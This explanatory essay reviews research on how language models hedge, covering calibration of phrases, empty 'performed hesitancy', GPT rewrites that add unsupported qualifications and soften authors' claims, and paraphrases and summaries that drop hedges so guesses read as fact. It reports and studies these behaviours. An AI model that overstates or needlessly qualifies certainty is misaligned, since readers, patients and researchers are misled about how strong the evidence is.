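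Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed from subject to subject. The models averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking on every subject and 0 means no relationship. A phrase that went with more accurate answers in law could easily go with less accurate ones in medicine. The accuracy of answers given with the same phrase also tended to vary with the difficulty of the questions (an average correlation of 0.76). The models evidently didn't switch to weaker phrases often enough when the questions got harder.

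Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for having almost no phrases whose accompanying answers were right less than 10 per cent of the time. This seems unfair, because every question was yes-or-no or multiple-choice with four or five options, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least 20 per cent of the time.

### Do the words follow the model's own confidence?

The accuracy behind a phrase might vary because the model misjudges hard questions, even if it always uses the phrase at the same level of internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore left accuracy out of the main measure. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, then generated extra responses to each question and counted how many contradicted the original sentence:

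internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting responses ÷ extra responses)

If 4 of 20 extra responses contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in it is 0.8. The average confidence across all sentences that contain "I think" is the confidence that the phrase stands for in that dataset.

When Liu and Cohan applied these values to new questions from the same dataset, GPT-5's average error was 0.11. On other datasets, it was 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. This makes prediction easy, but readers learn little from the choice of phrase.

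When unhedged answers were counted as if "no hedge" were another phrase, most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently across datasets, with correlations of at least 0.68. Without those answers, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it didn't fall for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model in that comparison. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge seems to carry more information than which hedge it is, and readers may be reading too much into a chatbot's choice between "probably" and "possibly".

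Readers add another source of error. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compares all three kinds of confidence in seven languages. Seven to ten people per language read 80 hedged answers and gave the range of probability they thought each one expressed. The researchers used these ranges to convert the hedges of 23 versions of open models into probabilities, then compared those probabilities with the models' accuracy.

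On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal word probabilities matched accuracy best, hedges did worse, and percentages that the models stated in words did worst. Asking for a hedge also seemed to make the word probabilities less accurate. Their average gap from accuracy was 11 points with an ordinary prompt and 28 points when the model also had to express its confidence. When the models wrote free answers, both hedges and word probabilities did poorly, with average gaps of 49 points for hedges and 54 for word probabilities. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

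Telling a model to hedge when unsure can bring the confidence it conveys closer to its accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used human ratings to train a small program that estimates how confident an answer sounds to readers. On a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-5 mini was right only about 20 per cent of the time, and the confidence its answers conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 points. With the instruction to hedge, the gap fell to 34 points. AUC, the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one, rose from 0.76 to 0.81. For Qwen3 235B, it rose from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.70. An answer such as "I don't know" counted as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may have come from the models declining to answer.

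Tao and colleagues also improved a smaller Qwen model by training it on hedged answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a method for long answers that directly addresses the placement problem. The model breaks its answer into separate claims and gives each a probability, and training brings those probabilities closer to the claims' actual accuracy.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

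Models might place hedges badly because their estimates of how likely a claim is are wrong, or because they put a correct estimate into the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) isolated the second problem by giving nine models the numbers. In one scenario, a model was given 100 estimates of next year's flood risk (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on). It had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the flood was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

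The score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when a model chose stronger terms for higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, the next best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78, and several small models did far worse. GPT-5.4's choices also differed from published meanings of the terms, such as those on the climate panel's scale, by an average of only 8 percentage points.

No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the forecast, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. Stating the two relevant figures in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words.

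The certainty test was probably too harsh. Even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would be a strange way to describe them, yet models lost marks for not using the term. When the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the forecast instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still much lower than its score for likelihood. A marker such as "likely, limited evidence" needs both kinds of word, and models seem to do worse on the part about evidence.

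### Hesitation that signals nothing

AI systems can also express doubt without specifying which claim is doubtful or why. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy", such as calling an issue complex and then moving on. The study compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75 by human experts and 75 by other human writers. All the human essays appeared before ChatGPT.

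The AI essays had about 11 such expressions per hundred sentences, compared with about 6 for both human groups. AI essays also more often ended by leaving the question open (18 of 75, compared with 2 by experts and 6 by the other writers). More informative markers, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, appeared about 24 times per hundred sentences in the AI essays, between the rates for experts (28) and other writers (18).

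Bakhshi had a language model classify the expressions and didn't check the results against human judgements. The classification also depended on wording, but a phrase like "remains an open question" is informative if the question really is open. The prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this reduced the empty hesitation, but it could just as easily have encouraged the models to make a show of uncertainty.

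*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* provides better evidence because it compares the doubts a model adds with the original text. Twelve models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, to make the paragraphs hold up under peer review. Another model then counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph and checked whether the rewrite had weakened or withdrawn the authors' claims.

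| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened, all paragraphs | Claims retracted, all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

Newer GPT models added many more doubts than older ones, the opposite of the complaint about the models of 2023. When the prompt asked only for the paragraph to be polished, the models added practically none. When asked to make it scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6-astra still added about 80 per cent as many as it did under the peer-review prompt. The models added the most when the prompt named a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications then.

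Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected the authors' overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. AI reviewers gave the qualified versions higher scores, while a small group of human readers found them harder to read. If companies train models on AI reviewers' scores, the models could add more of these qualifications.

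### How "may" becomes "is"

To reword a text accurately, a model has to keep its hedges, but it doesn't need to judge whether the claims are true. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep hedges, using 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the scientific ones as newspaper copy and the medical ones in plain language for patients. One radiology report listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease without a hedge.

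To measure such changes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and decide whether one expressed more certainty. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed. The main result is the share of rewrites in which certainty changed in either direction:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
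|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For science, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered it about equally often. For radiology, Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it. Increases were most common in the scientific sentences that started out least certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made between 50 and 75 per cent of them sound firmer. These are the sentences where losing a hedge is most likely to make speculation look like fact.

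The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because a slight change counted as much as a complete reversal and people often disagree about such changes. In a check with 129 people, the AI judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human opinion, which is modest but higher than the 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge was therefore probably at least as reliable as a single human rater.

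Belem and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's own view of a claim and the change in the claim's certainty. They suggest that models may strengthen claims because they have picked up the habits of science journalism, or because they learned in training that people prefer decisive answers. Neither explanation has direct support yet.

The researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output, for up to five rounds in all. Most of the change in scientific sentences happened in the first round, but in radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 per cent after five. Medical text may be more vulnerable because it contains about three times as many markers of uncertainty, and each round is another chance to drop one.

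Larger models still changed the certainty of many sentences. In news-style rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1 per cent, slightly more than its smallest version, but it mostly lowered certainty. It raised certainty in 15.1 per cent of the rewrites, so it must have lowered it in 31 per cent. This fits *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, which reports that GPT models have grown more cautious. On radiology sentences, though, most of GPT-5.4's errors raised certainty (16.2 of 19.0 per cent).

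Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt for rewriting scientific sentences, telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty. Together these reduced changes in certainty from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent of paraphrases, and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent of news versions. The instruction about certainty made increases about as rare as decreases, but this balance doesn't help someone reading a single rewrite, since about two in five still changed the certainty. Making the models always pick their most probable next word made the results worse. The researchers suggest comparing every rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, which seems sensible but is untested.

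### Summaries, abstracts and press releases

People probably ask chatbots for summaries more often than for paraphrases of single sentences. Belem and colleagues extended their test to summaries of 500 academic abstracts, in a task meant to resemble a literature review. The five small models changed the certainty of 15.0 to 24.8 per cent of the claims that the judge could match with the original. They did this less often than with single sentences, but the changes were more one-sided, with increases 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In radiology reports, models changed only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences.

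These results are less reliable than the ones for single sentences because the researchers haven't checked the matching against human judgements. They also cover only claims with a counterpart in the output, so the measure doesn't count a guess that a summary leaves out. If the summary keeps the guess but drops the sentence explaining how weak the evidence is, the measure could easily miss the loss.

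Abstracts of published machine-learning papers show a similar trend. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. *SciZoom* argues that a change in scientific norms would also have increased assertive language, so AI writing tools seem to be the cause. That argument is weak, since authors can drop hedges without adding stronger verbs. The count also doesn't show which authors used AI, or whether the claims that lost hedges were doubtful.

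People also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30 per cent of scientific findings become exaggerated as they pass through press releases, news and social media. In the trial of health press releases, most news stories dropped the explicit statement about cause and effect.

As a rough comparison, Belem and colleagues applied their measure to human-written news versions of the same scientific findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9 per cent of them, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 per cent of the AI versions. The human writers had different aims and may have known more about the studies, so the difference doesn't prove that people are better at the task, but it makes it hard to argue that the models were just imitating the average journalist.

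### When a claim leaves its page

Nearly all the evidence on rewriting concerns inline hedges and similar wording. None of these experiments tested whether a section heading, a label or a citation stays with a claim when someone quotes or summarises it, so most of this comparison is inferred from how each marker works.

| Marker on the golf-course guess | If someone quotes the sentence | If a model summarises the passage | Evidence |
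|---|---|---|---|
| Inline hedge ("may have") | Stays, as part of the sentence | Can easily disappear in the rewording | Tests of paraphrases, news versions and summaries |
| "Speculation" section | The heading stays behind | Disappears if the summary merges the sections | Inference |
| "Speculative" label | Stays if the quotation includes the word; a colour or pop-up may not copy | Disappears unless the model treats it as part of the claim | Inference |
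| No citation, while other claims have one | The contrast with the other claims disappears | One citation may end up covering several claims | Inference |

An inline hedge therefore has an advantage in exact quotation, because someone would have to cut words out of the sentence to remove it. In a paraphrase the advantage may reverse, because a model can drop a short hedge and the sentence will still be fluent. A heading or label is more conspicuous and might instruct the model more clearly, but the model might equally treat it as formatting. The tables from Kent's office were hard to copy without the red warning printed over them, whereas text on a screen can easily be copied without its heading or label.

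Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving models the same guesses with each kind of marker and asking for a summary. They would need to count guesses restated as facts separately from guesses left out, because otherwise a marker that made models drop every guess would look like a success.

When a missing citation is what marks a sentence as a guess, the mark disappears once someone repeats the sentence and cites a source for it. Suppose a chatbot writes the version of the lake passage with citations, and the county newsletter repeats the golf-course sentence, correctly naming the chatbot's answer as its source. A local reporter then cites the newsletter, and a second chatbot cites both the newsletter and the reporter's article. The golf-course sentence now has more citations than the sentence about warm water, though its wording hasn't changed and nobody in this chain has tested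 the water.
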